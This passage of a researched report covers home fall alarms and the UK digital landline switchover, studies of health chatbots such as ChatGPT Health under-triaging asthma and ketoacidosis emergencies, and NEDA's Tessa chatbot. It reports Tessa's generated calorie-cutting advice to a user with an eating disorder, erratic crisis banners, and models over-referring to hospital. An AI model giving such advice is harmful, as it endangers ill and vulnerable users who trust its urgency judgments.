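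The same cameras raised about 0.18 false alerts per resident per day, or 66 a year. The Cambridge participants each fell about 2.4 times a year, so the detector would raise 1.6 real alerts a year and 66 false ones, which means about 1 alert in 41 would be real. A false alert at home can take less work to deal with than one in a care home, because the operator can ask through the base unit whether everything is all right. It takes much more if the person is in the garden and doesn't answer, because somebody then has to drive over.

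A flat with a dog, visitors and several rooms could produce very different rates.

False alarms can also put people off. One woman in the Cambridge study refused a pendant because she thought it would keep going off by mistake. She lived in sheltered housing with an alarm cord in each room, and often left the kitchen and bathroom lights off for fear of pulling the wrong cord, which is dangerous for someone who falls easily.

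Keeping the button when adding a fall detector makes sense because someone whose fall the detector misses may still be able to press the button. But both usually depend on the same connection to the monitoring centre.

### How an alarm goes dead

One man in the Cambridge study did press his pendant, but nothing happened, because there had been a power cut the day before. He got himself into an armchair and waited a couple of hours for his carer. Britain's move from analogue to digital telephone lines has made it much more important to check beforehand that an alarm will connect.

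An older base unit sends its message to the monitoring centre as sounds over an ordinary telephone line. A digital line turns sound into data and sends it through a broadband router. People can still follow speech if a little of it is lost, but the digital line can corrupt the alarm's signals. Whether it does depends on the model of alarm, its signalling, the type of line and the monitoring centre's equipment. An owner whose phone calls sound normal could therefore reasonably assume that the alarm works too, when it may not.

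The unit may also have lost its connection during the changeover, for instance if it is still plugged into the old wall socket. Power cuts now matter more, because the old network supplied its own electricity, while a router needs mains power or a battery. An analogue alarm's internal battery typically lasts 12 to 24 hours, but if the alarm depends on a router with a one-hour battery, it can call for help for only the first hour of a power cut.

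Ofcom, the communications regulator, requires providers to offer customers who depend on their landline at least one hour of access to the emergency services during a power cut. DHSC and DSIT point out that no such duty covers alarm calls, because alarms dial a monitoring centre rather than 999.

### Customers who did not respond

Some alarms failed after the switch, and the plan records serious incidents, including a small number of deaths. In some cases nobody had correctly identified the customer as an alarm user, and in others the device had technical problems with its new connection.

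In November and December 2023 Virgin Media reported several serious incidents to Ofcom, which opened an investigation on 12 December. Virgin Media paused its migrations that month and, on 18 December, signed a charter with the government and other major providers. The providers promised not to move anyone involuntarily until they were fully confident they were taking all possible steps to protect vulnerable people, and not to move an alarm user until the customer, the alarm company or the provider had confirmed that the alarm would work. Providers later agreed to restart involuntary moves on a smaller scale, according to the UK government's *Vulnerable people using safety alarms to be better protected*.

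Ofcom (2025) fined Virgin Media £23.8 million on 1 December 2025 for failures between August 2022 and December 2023. The company had not properly identified and recorded which customers had alarms. It had also disconnected customers it knew had alarms if they did not engage with the move to digital landlines. While they were disconnected, their alarms could not reach a monitoring centre. Ofcom found that this put thousands of vulnerable people at direct risk of harm, and that the company knew of the risks.

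In Seogwipo, somebody visits after 48 hours of silence, whereas Virgin Media could cut off the alarm of a customer who didn't respond to the company. Customers who don't respond include some who are ill, confused or in hospital, so the policy probably harmed some of those who most needed the line.

The fine would have been £34 million without a 30% discount for admitting liability and settling. Ofcom's *Investigation into Virgin Media’s compliance with rules relating to vulnerable consumers* (2023) also covered the separate duty to ensure uninterrupted access to emergency services. Ofcom gave priority to the treatment of alarm users and made no finding on that duty.

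Virgin Media has since identified and contacted 42,991 customers with alarms, which is not the number it disconnected. It now keeps trying to reach people who do not respond, but it can't do so forever because the analogue network will close. The company is working with local authorities on what to do about anyone it hasn't reached by then.

### Who has an alarm?

More than 600 companies provide telephone services in the UK, and most know nothing about alarms. Councils know whom they have supplied, but some people buy an alarm themselves. Telephone companies could ask their customers. Sky asks those who are joining or upgrading whether they have a medical alarm and, if so, whether they have checked with its supplier that it will work.

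Telecompaper's *Ofcom secures telecare customer commitments from BT* reports that Ofcom found weaknesses in a BT calling campaign, including that staff could make mistakes when checking whether a customer had an alarm. Jackson's *Ofcom secure BT changes to protect vulnerable UK users* (2026) reports that BT agreed to changes and that Ofcom closed the process in September 2026.

The plan's other main method is to match records. Councils share the telephone numbers of their alarm users, and the industry body TSA is compiling the numbers that alarms dial, so that providers can check both against customer records. If that means looking for past calls to a monitoring centre, it will miss any alarm that has never made one, so someone who keeps her pendant on a chair would also be hard to find.

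A visit takes far more time than a telephone call, but it is more reliable because an engineer tests the alarm itself and doesn't depend on what the customer believes about it. The provider KCOM sends engineers to vulnerable alarm users. The engineer tests the alarm before and after the change to a digital line and contacts the monitoring centre. If the alarm fails on the digital line, the engineer puts the analogue line back and does not leave until the alarm works.

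Some people are hard to help even then. In a trial in Stockport, the alarm service Carecall scored its customers on 14 factors and identified the 191 most vulnerable. Of those it contacted, 90% got an appointment, and 96% of the appointments ended in a successful upgrade. This means about 86% of those contacted were upgraded. If Carecall contacted all 191, about 26 still had their old equipment.

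### 1.4 million lines left

The switch-off was originally due by the end of 2025. Computer Weekly's *Openreach puts a stop to copper for another million UK premises* reports that in May 2024 BT moved its date to January 2027, with changes meant to protect vulnerable customers. Openreach, the BT company that runs most of the network, is now due to switch off on 31 January 2027, and Virgin Media O2 and KCOM will follow later that year.

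With less than two months to go, 1.4 million of the original 35.2 million lines had still not moved, according to UA.News' *UK minister urges operators to protect vulnerable subscribers*, a summary of a letter from the telecoms minister, Ian Murray. ISPreview's *Openreach Says No BIG BANG in Jan 2027* (2026) put the figure at 1.9 million in June. If both figures count the same lines, about half a million moved in nearly six months, and at that pace the rest would take well over a year. Neither figure shows how many of the lines have an alarm.

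Openreach rules out an extension but says there will be no "big bang" for consumers on 1 February. Lines that have not moved may go onto a temporary emergency service that keeps basic voice calls working, according to TechRadar's *Openreach*. Working voice calls do not guarantee that an alarm will connect. BT planned an interim line, available until 2030, that keeps the old alarm working and supplies its own power, but only for homes without broadband on the line. The provider NOW says that if customers on its old service do nothing, alarms that use the fixed line will stop working after the switch-off date.

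Openreach says it has spent a year making sure alarm users can move to digital landlines safely. Digital Poverty Alliance's *DPA backs calls to delay digital landline switchover to 2030* describes people whose equipment no longer works and customers who got a single email before they lost their landline. The charity has a good case for more help, but a three-year delay would also be risky because the analogue network is failing more often, spare parts are hard to get, and the engineers who understand it are retiring.

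Digital alarms can also lose their connection when a network closes. Many connect through a mobile SIM, and mobile operators plan to close the older 2G and 3G networks by the end of 2033 at the latest. Someone will then need to find the alarms that still depend on those networks.

### A test signal every day

Link supervision finds a dead connection without waiting for an emergency, in four steps:

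1. The base unit sends a short signal to the monitoring centre at a fixed interval, T.
2. Software at the centre compares the signals that arrive with a list of every unit that should have sent one.
3. If a signal is missing after a short period of grace, g, the software raises an alarm.
4. A named person contacts the owner, arranges the repair and provides other cover until the unit works again, which takes a time r.

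If a line fails just after a successful test, nobody knows until the next one is overdue. The longest time a dead line can go unnoticed is therefore

T + g,

and the average, for a failure at a random moment, is T/2 + g. The owner is without protection for up to T + g + r, so a daily test is of little use if the repair request then waits for a week.

The table leaves out g and r. Its last column gives the chance that a person will fall while alone and be unable to get up during the time the line is dead and nobody knows, based on the Cambridge rate of about 1.3 such falls a year.

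| Test interval | Average time unnoticed | Longest time unnoticed | Chance of such a fall meanwhile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 days | 15 days | 30 days | 1 in 19 |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 7 days | 1 in 80 |
| 24 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours | 1 in 560 |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 1 in 13,000 |

If nobody tests the alarm, the fault goes unnoticed until somebody presses the button, perhaps by accident. In the Cambridge study, people with an alarm used it after a fall of this kind about once every three years.

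Testing more often also creates more false reports of dead lines. Carecall supports about 4,800 people. If each unit sent a signal every hour and 1 in 100 was lost harmlessly, the centre would get about 1,150 false reports a day. Waiting for two missed signals in a row would cut this to about 12, if the losses are independent. A dead line would then go unnoticed for two hours at most. A power cut would still stop many units from signalling at once, but the centre would have a list of the people left without a working alarm.

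Staff at Progress Lifeline, an alarm provider, used to telephone about 1,000 tenants a month to check that their equipment worked. An automated system now makes the calls when the centre is not busy and asks people to press their alarm. In recent testing, 40% of people did not respond. Of the 60% who did, 77% made a test call and 23% reported a problem.

Finding 138 problems is well worth one minute of an operator's time. A test press also checks that the pendant works and that its owner can find it, which a signal from the base unit does not. But monthly tests limit how long a fault can go unnoticed to 30 days only for people who respond every month. If everyone had a 60% chance of responding to each test, a fault would go unnoticed for 35 days on average, and some people may never respond, as in Jeongeup. Link supervision would treat each of the 400 silent homes as an alarm, and somebody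 would have to find out why it was silent.

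## Health chatbots that advise whether to seek a clinician

If a chatbot under-triages a case, meaning it judges the case less urgent than it is, the person may stay at home with an emergency, and no professional will know that they asked. Nobody has a list of the people who ask a chatbot whether their symptoms can wait, whereas a monitoring centre that tests its alarms every day has a list of homes whose alarms have stopped responding.

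On 7 January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which answers health questions and lets users in the US connect their medical records. One of its stated purposes was to recommend how urgently someone should follow up with a clinician. Researchers at Mount Sinai, a hospital group in New York, began testing it two days later. That February, their paper *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026, Nature Medicine) reported that it had recommended less urgent care than was needed in 52% of emergencies.

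### Sixty cases, 960 answers

The researchers wrote 30 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results and vital signs. They then varied four details in each of the 60 cases: whether the patient was Black or white, whether the patient was a man or a woman, whether the case included a misleading remark, such as a friend saying it was nothing serious, and whether it included an obstacle, such as a lack of transport. These details combine in 16 ways, so the 60 cases produced 960 answers.

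Three physicians independently judged the correct urgency of each case using clinical guidelines and their own experience, and they agreed closely. They used four levels: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and go to the emergency department now. In half the cases, the physicians accepted either of two neighbouring levels. The table covers the other half, where only one level was right.

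| Correct level | Cases | Answers | Right | Too low | Too high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% | n/a | 64.8% |
| Doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| Doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | n/a |

The errors cluster at both ends of the scale. For emergencies, the chatbot got 48.4% of answers right (31 out of 64). Some press accounts give 48% as the failure rate, probably because the paper's abstract puts that number right after the word "failures". Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026) wrongly reports that 64.8% of people who were safe were told to seek immediate care. Most of those answers recommended an ordinary appointment, and none sent the person to an emergency department.

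The 64 emergency answers cover only two illnesses. According to the supplement by Ramaswamy and colleagues, the chatbot under-triaged a worsening asthma attack in 28 of 32 answers and diabetic ketoacidosis in 5 of 32. It was also tested on four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta) and sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 answers. Across all six illnesses, it under-triaged the patient in 33 of 192 answers, or 17%.

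One of the journal's reviewers made much the same point in the peer review file for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. The reviewer added that 960 answers make the test look larger than it is, since most of the variations hardly changed the outcome. Asking about the same asthma attack 16 times measures how consistent the chatbot is, but provides no evidence about illnesses that weren't tested.

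Another reviewer doubted that emergencies matter much here, because people in danger tend to call an ambulance. They probably do for a stroke or a severe allergic reaction, both of which the chatbot recognised. Someone with asthma who can still talk, or a diabetic who feels thirsty and slightly sick, is much more likely to be unsure and ask the chatbot. The 17% could therefore understate how often the chatbot fails, even though 52% overstates it for emergencies in general.

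The misleading remarks had less effect than the coverage suggests. They had no measurable effect in the clear cases. In cases where two levels were acceptable, the recommendation shifted in 13.3% of answers with such a remark and 3.3% without. Nearly all the shifted answers stayed within the acceptable range, and 21 of the 40 shifts were towards less urgent care.

### A case of "mild" ketoacidosis

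In diabetic ketoacidosis, the body has too little insulin, so it breaks down fat instead of sugar, which makes acid build up in the blood. It can be fatal without treatment. The patient in the test is a 23-year-old with type 1 diabetes, male in half of the versions and female in the other half. The patient is very thirsty, urinates often and feels slightly nauseous, but is alert and can keep down sips of water.

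When the chatbot had only these symptoms, it recommended the emergency department all 16 times. The other version added blood tests that confirmed the diagnosis by showing high blood sugar, ketones and acidic blood. Given those results, the chatbot instead recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in 5 of 16 answers.

The explanations in those five answers identified the problem, but the recommendation was still to wait. One described the pattern as "most consistent with early or mild diabetic ketoacidosis", and others noted that the condition could get worse. They then cited normal potassium, normal kidney function or the ability to drink as reassuring. Ramaswamy and colleagues think the model confused ketoacidosis with ordinary high blood sugar. The reassuring signs show only the patient's state at that moment, and the danger is that the patient will deteriorate over the next few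 hours.

Of the five errors, four were among the eight answers about a Black patient and one was among the eight about a white patient. With so few answers, the difference could easily be chance. Race had no significant effect in the study as a whole, but the study was too small to rule one out.

Suppose a real patient reads such an answer at eleven at night. It ends with advice to see a doctor in the next day or two, so he goes to bed. If he takes more insulin and recovers, nobody learns of the error. If he gets worse and calls an ambulance, hospital staff will treat the ketoacidosis but may not ask what he read beforehand. If he dies, the conversation is on his phone, which a coroner may not examine.

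This means the error goes unnoticed. A nurse on a telephone line can also tell a patient to wait, but the service has a record of the call, and a colleague may see it if the patient rings again.

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes automated monitoring of health answers for possible factual errors, and reports that the rate of flagged answers fell by 71% in two months. This monitoring is useful, but it could easily pass the ketoacidosis answers, because their mistake was in the advice. Their factual claims were correct, since ketoacidosis can progress and the potassium was normal. OpenAI also has no routine way of finding out what happened to the patient.

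OpenAI says more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness each week, so even a small error rate can affect many people. If 1 in 10,000 of them had an emergency they did not recognise, that would be 23,000 people a week, and a chatbot that missed 5% of those emergencies would advise 1,150 people to wait.

### Crisis banners that come and go

ChatGPT Health can show a "Help is available" banner with a link to 988, the US suicide and crisis line, where a person takes over. In one test case, a 27-year-old patient had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 answers when the case gave only symptoms, but in none when it also included normal blood test results, which have no bearing on the risk of suicide.

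Ramaswamy and colleagues then tested five more suicidal patients, for a total of seven, each in two versions. The banner appeared at least once in 4 of the 14 cases. According to the counts in their supplement, it appeared in 16 of 96 answers (17%) for patients who had a method in mind and in 25 of 128 (20%) for the others. They call this pattern inverted because the banner was less likely for patients with a method, but the two rates are practically the same and don't really support that. The pattern is better described as erratic, which is still bad because users can't learn when to rely on the banner.

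Other tests found similar gaps. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, 12 of 30 answers from ChatGPT included a complete crisis response, compared with 8 of 30 from Google's Gemini and 4 of 30 from Doubao, a Chinese chatbot.

### The reply from OpenAI

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, the company argues that ChatGPT Health is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, not for giving a verdict on a single message. The company also pointed out that only a limited number of people had access while it worked on safety.

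The study's prompt did rule out such a conversation. It instructed the chatbot to use only the information in the message and to choose one of four letters, even if it would normally ask for more details. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined how much these restrictions matter. They could not access ChatGPT Health in Australia, so they gave the same 60 cases, without the racial and other variations, to six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They then changed the wording of the question and the form of the answer. The table gives the results for the asthma and ketoacidosis cases.

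| Question | Answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original prompt | One letter, with explanation | 16.7% |
| Original wording | Free text | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50.0% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter only | 20.8% |

The free-text answers were better than their scores, so the worst result coming from the most natural format is less awkward for OpenAI than it first appears. For ketoacidosis without blood tests, the models typically told the patient to check blood sugar and ketones straight away, to be seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they could not take them. The scale has no level between "now" and "within 24 to 48 hours", and the judges, which were two of the six models, often marked this advice as "within 24 to 48 hours". A physician who checked two of these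 answers considered them safe.

Conditional advice of this kind depends on the patient being able to follow it. A diabetic with test strips can check her ketones, but someone who is confused or has no strips has to notice the last clause of the advice and act on it. The models also asked the patient a question in 37% of all free-text answers, but the test ended without a reply. Fraile Navarro and colleagues consider a test with scripted replies the most important missing experiment.

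An earlier version of the paper claimed that natural conversation restores the models' performance. In one experiment with an asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in 0 of 25 answers when it had to choose a lettered option and in 25 of 25 when it could write freely. The effect was reversed with the original study's cases, and the researchers withdrew the general claim.

Their physician disagreed that the asthma patient needed an emergency department, and this patient accounts for 28 of the 33 original errors. The objection is reasonable for the version with symptoms only, in which he has used his inhaler four times and can still talk. It is weaker for the version with test results, which show slightly raised carbon dioxide. Carbon dioxide should be low in someone who is breathing hard, so the rise suggests that he is tiring. ChatGPT Health told him to wait in 13 of the 16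 answers to this version, some of which noted the carbon dioxide as a warning sign.

### How many needless trips is a missed emergency worth?

A chatbot can recognise that a case is probably dangerous and still recommend waiting, if it advises seeking care only when the probability of danger is high. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) tried to separate a model's estimate of the risk from the level of risk at which it recommends care. They asked several models how likely each patient was to need emergency care and, in a separate query, what the patient should do. Comparing the answers shows the probability at which each model starts advising people to go to hospital.

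The earlier rule for sending a carer changes slightly here, because Yamin and colleagues count a hospital trip as a harm only when it is needless. If a missed emergency is r times as bad as a needless trip, the threshold probability of an emergency for advising a trip is 1 / (1 + r). For r = 10, that is 1 in 11, or about 9%. If needless trips were ten times as bad as missed emergencies, it would be 10 in 11.

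All the models ranked the cases well by risk, including GPT-5-mini, the small model behind ChatGPT Health at the time of the study. ChatGPT Health had caught 48% of the emergencies and sent about 10% of the other cases to hospital. The stronger models caught 94% to 100% of the emergencies but sent 12% to 28% of the other cases to hospital. When Yamin and colleagues told GPT-5-mini in plain language that missing an emergency was five or ten times as bad as a needless trip, it caught roughly 50% more emergencies without making more needless referrals.

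An unstated priority explains only part of the problem. With GPT-5-mini's estimates, ChatGPT Health should have been able to catch more emergencies at the same rate of needless trips. OpenAI has not disclosed the chatbot's instructions, and the January version is no longer available, so outsiders can't determine what explains the rest.

False alarms also need more attention than they get in such tests. This set of cases has eight non-emergencies for every emergency. If only 1 in 1,000 people who ask about symptoms has an emergency, a false-alarm rate of 12% means about 120 needless trips to hospital for each emergency, and a rate of 28% means about 280. The real numbers would be lower, since many people ask about trivial complaints for which no chatbot would send them to hospital. But a chatbot that sends everyone to hospital will soon have the same problem as the sensors in South Australia,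 and its users have even less reason to keep following its advice.

### Newer models

No published re-test covers ChatGPT Health as it is now, but several cover newer models on similar tasks.

| System | Emergency cases | Under-triaged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT Health, January 2026 | Asthma and ketoacidosis | 33 of 64 (52%) |
| Six newer models, same prompt | Asthma and ketoacidosis | 8 of 48 (17%) |
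| 15 chatbots | Psychiatric emergencies | 23 of 415 (5.5%) |
| ChatGPT-5.5 | High-risk respiratory cases | 4 of 50 (8%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | High-risk respiratory cases | 8 of 50 (16%) |
| Grok 4.1 | High-risk respiratory cases | 11 of 50 (22%) |

The psychiatric result, with a confidence interval of 1.8% to 15.9%, comes from *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026). All 23 errors were recommendations to seek assessment within 24 to 48 hours. The respiratory results come from *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*.

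The 52% figure is therefore an outdated measure of how chatbots handle emergencies. The error on the ketoacidosis case with blood tests did not recur in any format that Fraile Navarro and colleagues tried. Asthma remains a weak point. With the original prompt, all eight errors by the newer models were on the asthma patient without test results, and even the best model in the respiratory test under-triaged 1 in 12 high-risk cases.

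Models also still tend to be too cautious about cases that don't need a clinician. In *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice*, 88% of the models' errors were advice to seek more care than necessary. The models recognised the two emergencies in at least 98% of trials, but with a plain prompt they correctly advised self-care in only 13.4% of the cases where it was enough.

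OpenAI claims that GPT-5.5 Instant, the model it gave free users in May 2026, is better at recognising when someone may need urgent care. In its own evaluation, physicians compared the model's answers with those written by other physicians and found that the model missed warning signs less often. OpenAI has not published the share of emergencies the model misses.

### When the patient does the typing

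All these tests use cases that clinicians or researchers wrote. Real people leave out information and may not follow the advice they get. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people a medical scenario and asked what they would do. Some, chosen at random, could consult one of three chatbots, while the control group used whatever they normally would, such as a web search.

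On their own, the chatbots chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases. People who used them chose correctly in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group. Participants often gave the chatbot too little information or did not follow a correct suggestion, so better medical knowledge alone would not have closed the gap. The models, which included GPT-4o, are now old, and a newer one might ask better questions. The chatbots did not leave people worse off than the searches they replaced.

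A study of actual patients by Cotte and colleagues, summarised in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment led to more appropriate patient care-seeking decisions* (Cheng, 2026), had more favourable results. It tracked what patients intended to do and what care they then sought after using a symptom checker. Patients were less uncertain afterwards and used health services more appropriately. The symptom checker was a dedicated self-assessment platform, so the results may not apply to a general chatbot. Wrong advice can also reduce uncertainty, as it would have for the patient with ketoacidosis, so being less uncertain only benefits patients when the advice is right.

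### Nurses on the telephone

A health chatbot most resembles a telephone line where a nurse decides how soon the caller needs to be seen. Huibers and colleagues (2011) reviewed the research on such lines in *Safety of telephone triage in out-of-hours care*. In studies of real calls, the decision was safe for 97% of all patients and for 89% of those with highly urgent problems. In ten studies where researchers phoned pretending to be high-risk patients, only 46% of the decisions were safe.

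The 46% in tests is close to the 48.4% for ChatGPT Health, so the chatbot's result does not by itself show that people should ring a nurse instead. The comparison favours the chatbot, however, because it was given the whole history, while the nurses had to draw it out by asking. The review also covers many services and illnesses, and its studies did not all define "safe" in the same way. The gap between 89% in real calls and 46% in tests is a reason not to treat any result from invented patients as an estimate of what happens in practice.

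Sumant Ranji, a hospital physician who directs a centre for diagnostic research in San Francisco, thinks human clinicians still do better in real-world triage, which he regards as the decisive test for these tools (*Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*). He is probably right for now, mainly because a nurse can ask questions, hear that a caller is short of breath and ring back an hour later. These advantages don't help people who cannot get through to a nurse or would never have rung one.

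### Is it a triage system in law?

Annex III of the European Union's AI Act lists high-risk uses, including systems that sort emergency calls, dispatch ambulances or triage patients in emergency healthcare. Providers of these systems must manage risks, keep logs, allow for human oversight and report serious incidents. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

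Software that ranks patients in a hospital's emergency department clearly falls under this entry. A general chatbot that is asked about chest pain probably doesn't, because the Act classifies a system by the purpose its provider intends, as set out in its instructions and advertising. A dedicated health chatbot is harder to place. OpenAI states that ChatGPT Health is not intended for diagnosis or treatment, but it also advertised advice on how urgently to see a clinician, which is close to a definition of triage. The wording of the entry seems to fit emergency services better than someone asking from home, so a provider could argue either side.

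The Act also treats a chatbot as high-risk if it counts as a medical device that needs an outside assessment, and those duties apply from 2 August 2028. At launch, OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT Health in the EU, Switzerland or the UK, according to *ChatGPT Health fails to escalate half of medical emergencies, research finds*. Europeans could still ask ordinary ChatGPT the same question.

In the United States, too, regulation depends largely on intended use. Software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing or treating disease, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can then require a review before sale. A 2016 law exempts some decision-support software, but only when the user is a health professional, so a chatbot for patients cannot rely on that exemption. It can instead go unregulated as a source of information. According to Gizmodo, FDA commissioner Marty Makary told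 Fox Business in early 2026 that some devices and software can provide health information without FDA regulation.

"Go to the emergency department now" and "see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours" are hard to describe as mere information. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that consumer health AI may need a safety evaluation before release, as medical devices do. Such an evaluation could have included the asthma and ketoacidosis cases, which took five people three days to run. It would have to be repeated whenever the company changes the model, and the model tested in the study was gone within months.

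## A helpline replaced by a chatbot

A safety evaluation also has to match what people later use the product for. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, helped fund a randomised trial of a chatbot called Tessa, with fairly good results. In 2023 NEDA closed its staffed helpline and pointed people to Tessa. The researchers had not tested Tessa as a helpline, and the company running it had changed the software since the trial. Tessa gave out dieting advice, and on 30 May, two days before the helpline's official closing date, NEDA announced that it had withdrawn the chatbot.

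### Four days in March

NEDA had run the helpline since 1999. Nearly 70,000 people used it in its last full year, according to WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*. The helpline had five or six paid staff, two supervisors and between 90 and 165 volunteers.

Abbie Harper, one of the helpline staff, gives the staff's side in Labor Notes' *A Union Busting Chatbot?* (2023). In 2022 they asked for adequate staffing, ongoing training and chances of promotion. They thought NEDA's response was inadequate and decided to form a union. The federal labour board's record of the election, NLRB's *National Eating Disorders Association* (2023), shows four votes in favour, none against and one void ballot. The labour board certified the result on 27 March 2023. Four days later, NEDA told the staff on a call that it would close the helpline and lay them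 off. In a recording of the call, the chair of NEDA's board speaks of "a transition to Tessa" around 1 June.

NEDA denied that the union had anything to do with it. Contacts had more than doubled since before the pandemic, and many came from people who were suicidal, suffering abuse or in a medical emergency. Managers told volunteers that the law now treated NEDA as a mandated reporter, which must report risks such as suicidality and child abuse, and that this had raised its insurance premiums. Lauren Smolar, a vice-president, said that the volunteers had no crisis training, that the helpline could not respond immediately to 46% of first contacts, and that replies could take 6 to 11 days.

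The waits are a serious point in NEDA's favour, because a chatbot answers at once. But the staff had already asked for more people and more training, which would have helped with both the waits and the lack of crisis skills. The timing also looks bad. NEDA probably didn't decide to close a 24-year-old service in four days, but the staff had first asked it to recognise their union the previous November, so even an earlier decision could have been retaliation. The union filed a charge with the labour board on 3 April. According to NLRB's *NEDA* (2023), the board approved the withdrawal on 31 May, so it never ruled on the charge.

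NEDA later disputed that Tessa had replaced the helpline. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) quotes a June statement in which NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that people may have conflated two separate decisions. Tessa had been on NEDA's website alongside the helpline since February 2022. But Thompson's email to volunteers on 31 March had announced a "pivot" to automated technology and named Tessa as the resource, so the volunteers had good reason to think Tessa was replacing the helpline.

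### Better than a waiting list

The trial, *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021), recruited 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder. According to The Hospitalist (2022), their average age was 21, and 352 got Tessa while 348 went on a waiting list. Tessa offered an introduction and eight scripted conversations on subjects such as media images, exercise and bingeing, at a suggested pace of two a week.

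After six months, worries about weight and shape had decreased slightly more in the Tessa group, by 0.19 of a standard deviation. If the changes follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen woman from the Tessa group would have improved more than one from the waiting list about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if Tessa had no effect. The odds of staying free of an eating disorder were about twice as high with Tessa, which is more impressive, though the confidence interval for the odds ratio was wide, from 1.26 to 3.59. Depression and anxiety did not change.

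Evelyn Attia, a psychiatrist at Columbia University who sat on NEDA's research council, said at the time that a waiting-list control makes it hard to compare Tessa with other kinds of help. The trial supports using Tessa for women who would otherwise get no help. Closing a helpline called for comparing the chatbot with a trained person, among people who were often already ill.

When the team that built Tessa tested the chatbot, they excluded people who screened positive for an eating disorder and gave them information on how to reach NEDA's helpline (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022, *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*). The helpline was therefore part of the safety arrangements for testing the chatbot that later replaced it.

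Reports differ on whom NEDA offered Tessa to. The Hospitalist wrote in early 2022 that NEDA had agreed to offer it both to people at risk and to people who screened positive. The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023) reports that NEDA offered it only to those at risk. But people who were ill were likely to try Tessa once the helpline was winding down.

Even the scripted version sometimes gave worrying replies. Chan and colleagues reviewed up to 52,129 comments from 2,409 users. One user, asked for a small healthy-eating goal, typed "Don't eat", and Tessa told her to pat herself on the back. The researchers changed the reply to a neutral thank-you but acknowledge that it still did not address the plan to stop eating. Tessa also had a keyword-triggered crisis module, which went off nine times. At least one of these was a mistake, triggered when a user described her negative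 talk about her body as "only hurting myself".

The team read the transcripts about once a month, which took 60 hours or less over half a year. These reviews were effective in improving the script, and by the last months the reviewers found only a few minor errors. Monthly reviews could not protect someone in immediate danger, and users were warned in the introduction that nobody was following the conversation in real time. On the helpline, staff monitored every emergency and took over from the volunteer if necessary.

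### Answers nobody had written

In the trial, Tessa could send only replies that people had written beforehand. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* disputes that this made it truly rule-based, because an algorithm classified the tone of each message. But an error in that algorithm could only make Tessa send the wrong prewritten reply, not compose a new one.

This changed in 2022, when Cass, the company that ran Tessa for NEDA free of charge, added a question-and-answer feature based on generative AI. Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, said NEDA's contract covered the upgrade. Thompson said Cass never told NEDA about it and NEDA would not have approved it. In a statement to Cheddar News, NEDA also claimed that someone had hacked the chatbot. Rauws's explanation that the new answers came from the generative AI feature is more plausible, since he was describing his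 own product and admitting that it had given an answer outside NEDA's guidelines once before. It is harder to say who is right about the contract.

Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had lived with an eating disorder since childhood, tried Tessa after hearing that the helpline was closing. Tessa suggested that she lose one to two pounds a week by eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. A doctor might give an overweight patient the same advice, but it encourages someone with anorexia to starve. Gizmodo's *Eating Disorder Helpline Takes Down Chatbot After Its Advice Goes Horribly Wrong* reports that Maxwell had told Tessa about her eating disorder. Rauws pointed out that the generated answers came with disclaimers, and that this one had recommended consulting a healthcare provider.

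NEDA's head of communications, Sarah Chase, had told Gizmodo that the chatbot "can't go off script", a claim that would have been justified for the version in the trial. She at first called Maxwell's post a lie, then briefly apologised when she saw the screenshots.

NEDA had already passed on a complaint in October 2022 that Tessa was dividing snacks into healthy and unhealthy ones. Rauws says those lines were scripted, and Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, the psychologist who helped lead the original team, says her team did not write them. That complaint came from the director of another eating disorders charity, and the later ones came from Maxwell and a psychologist, all of whom knew what was wrong with the advice. A user who wanted to lose weight regardless of the harm might have welcomed the advice and not complained, so the error would have been silent. More than 2,500 people had used Tessa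 by then, and outsiders can't tell how many of them got dieting tips.

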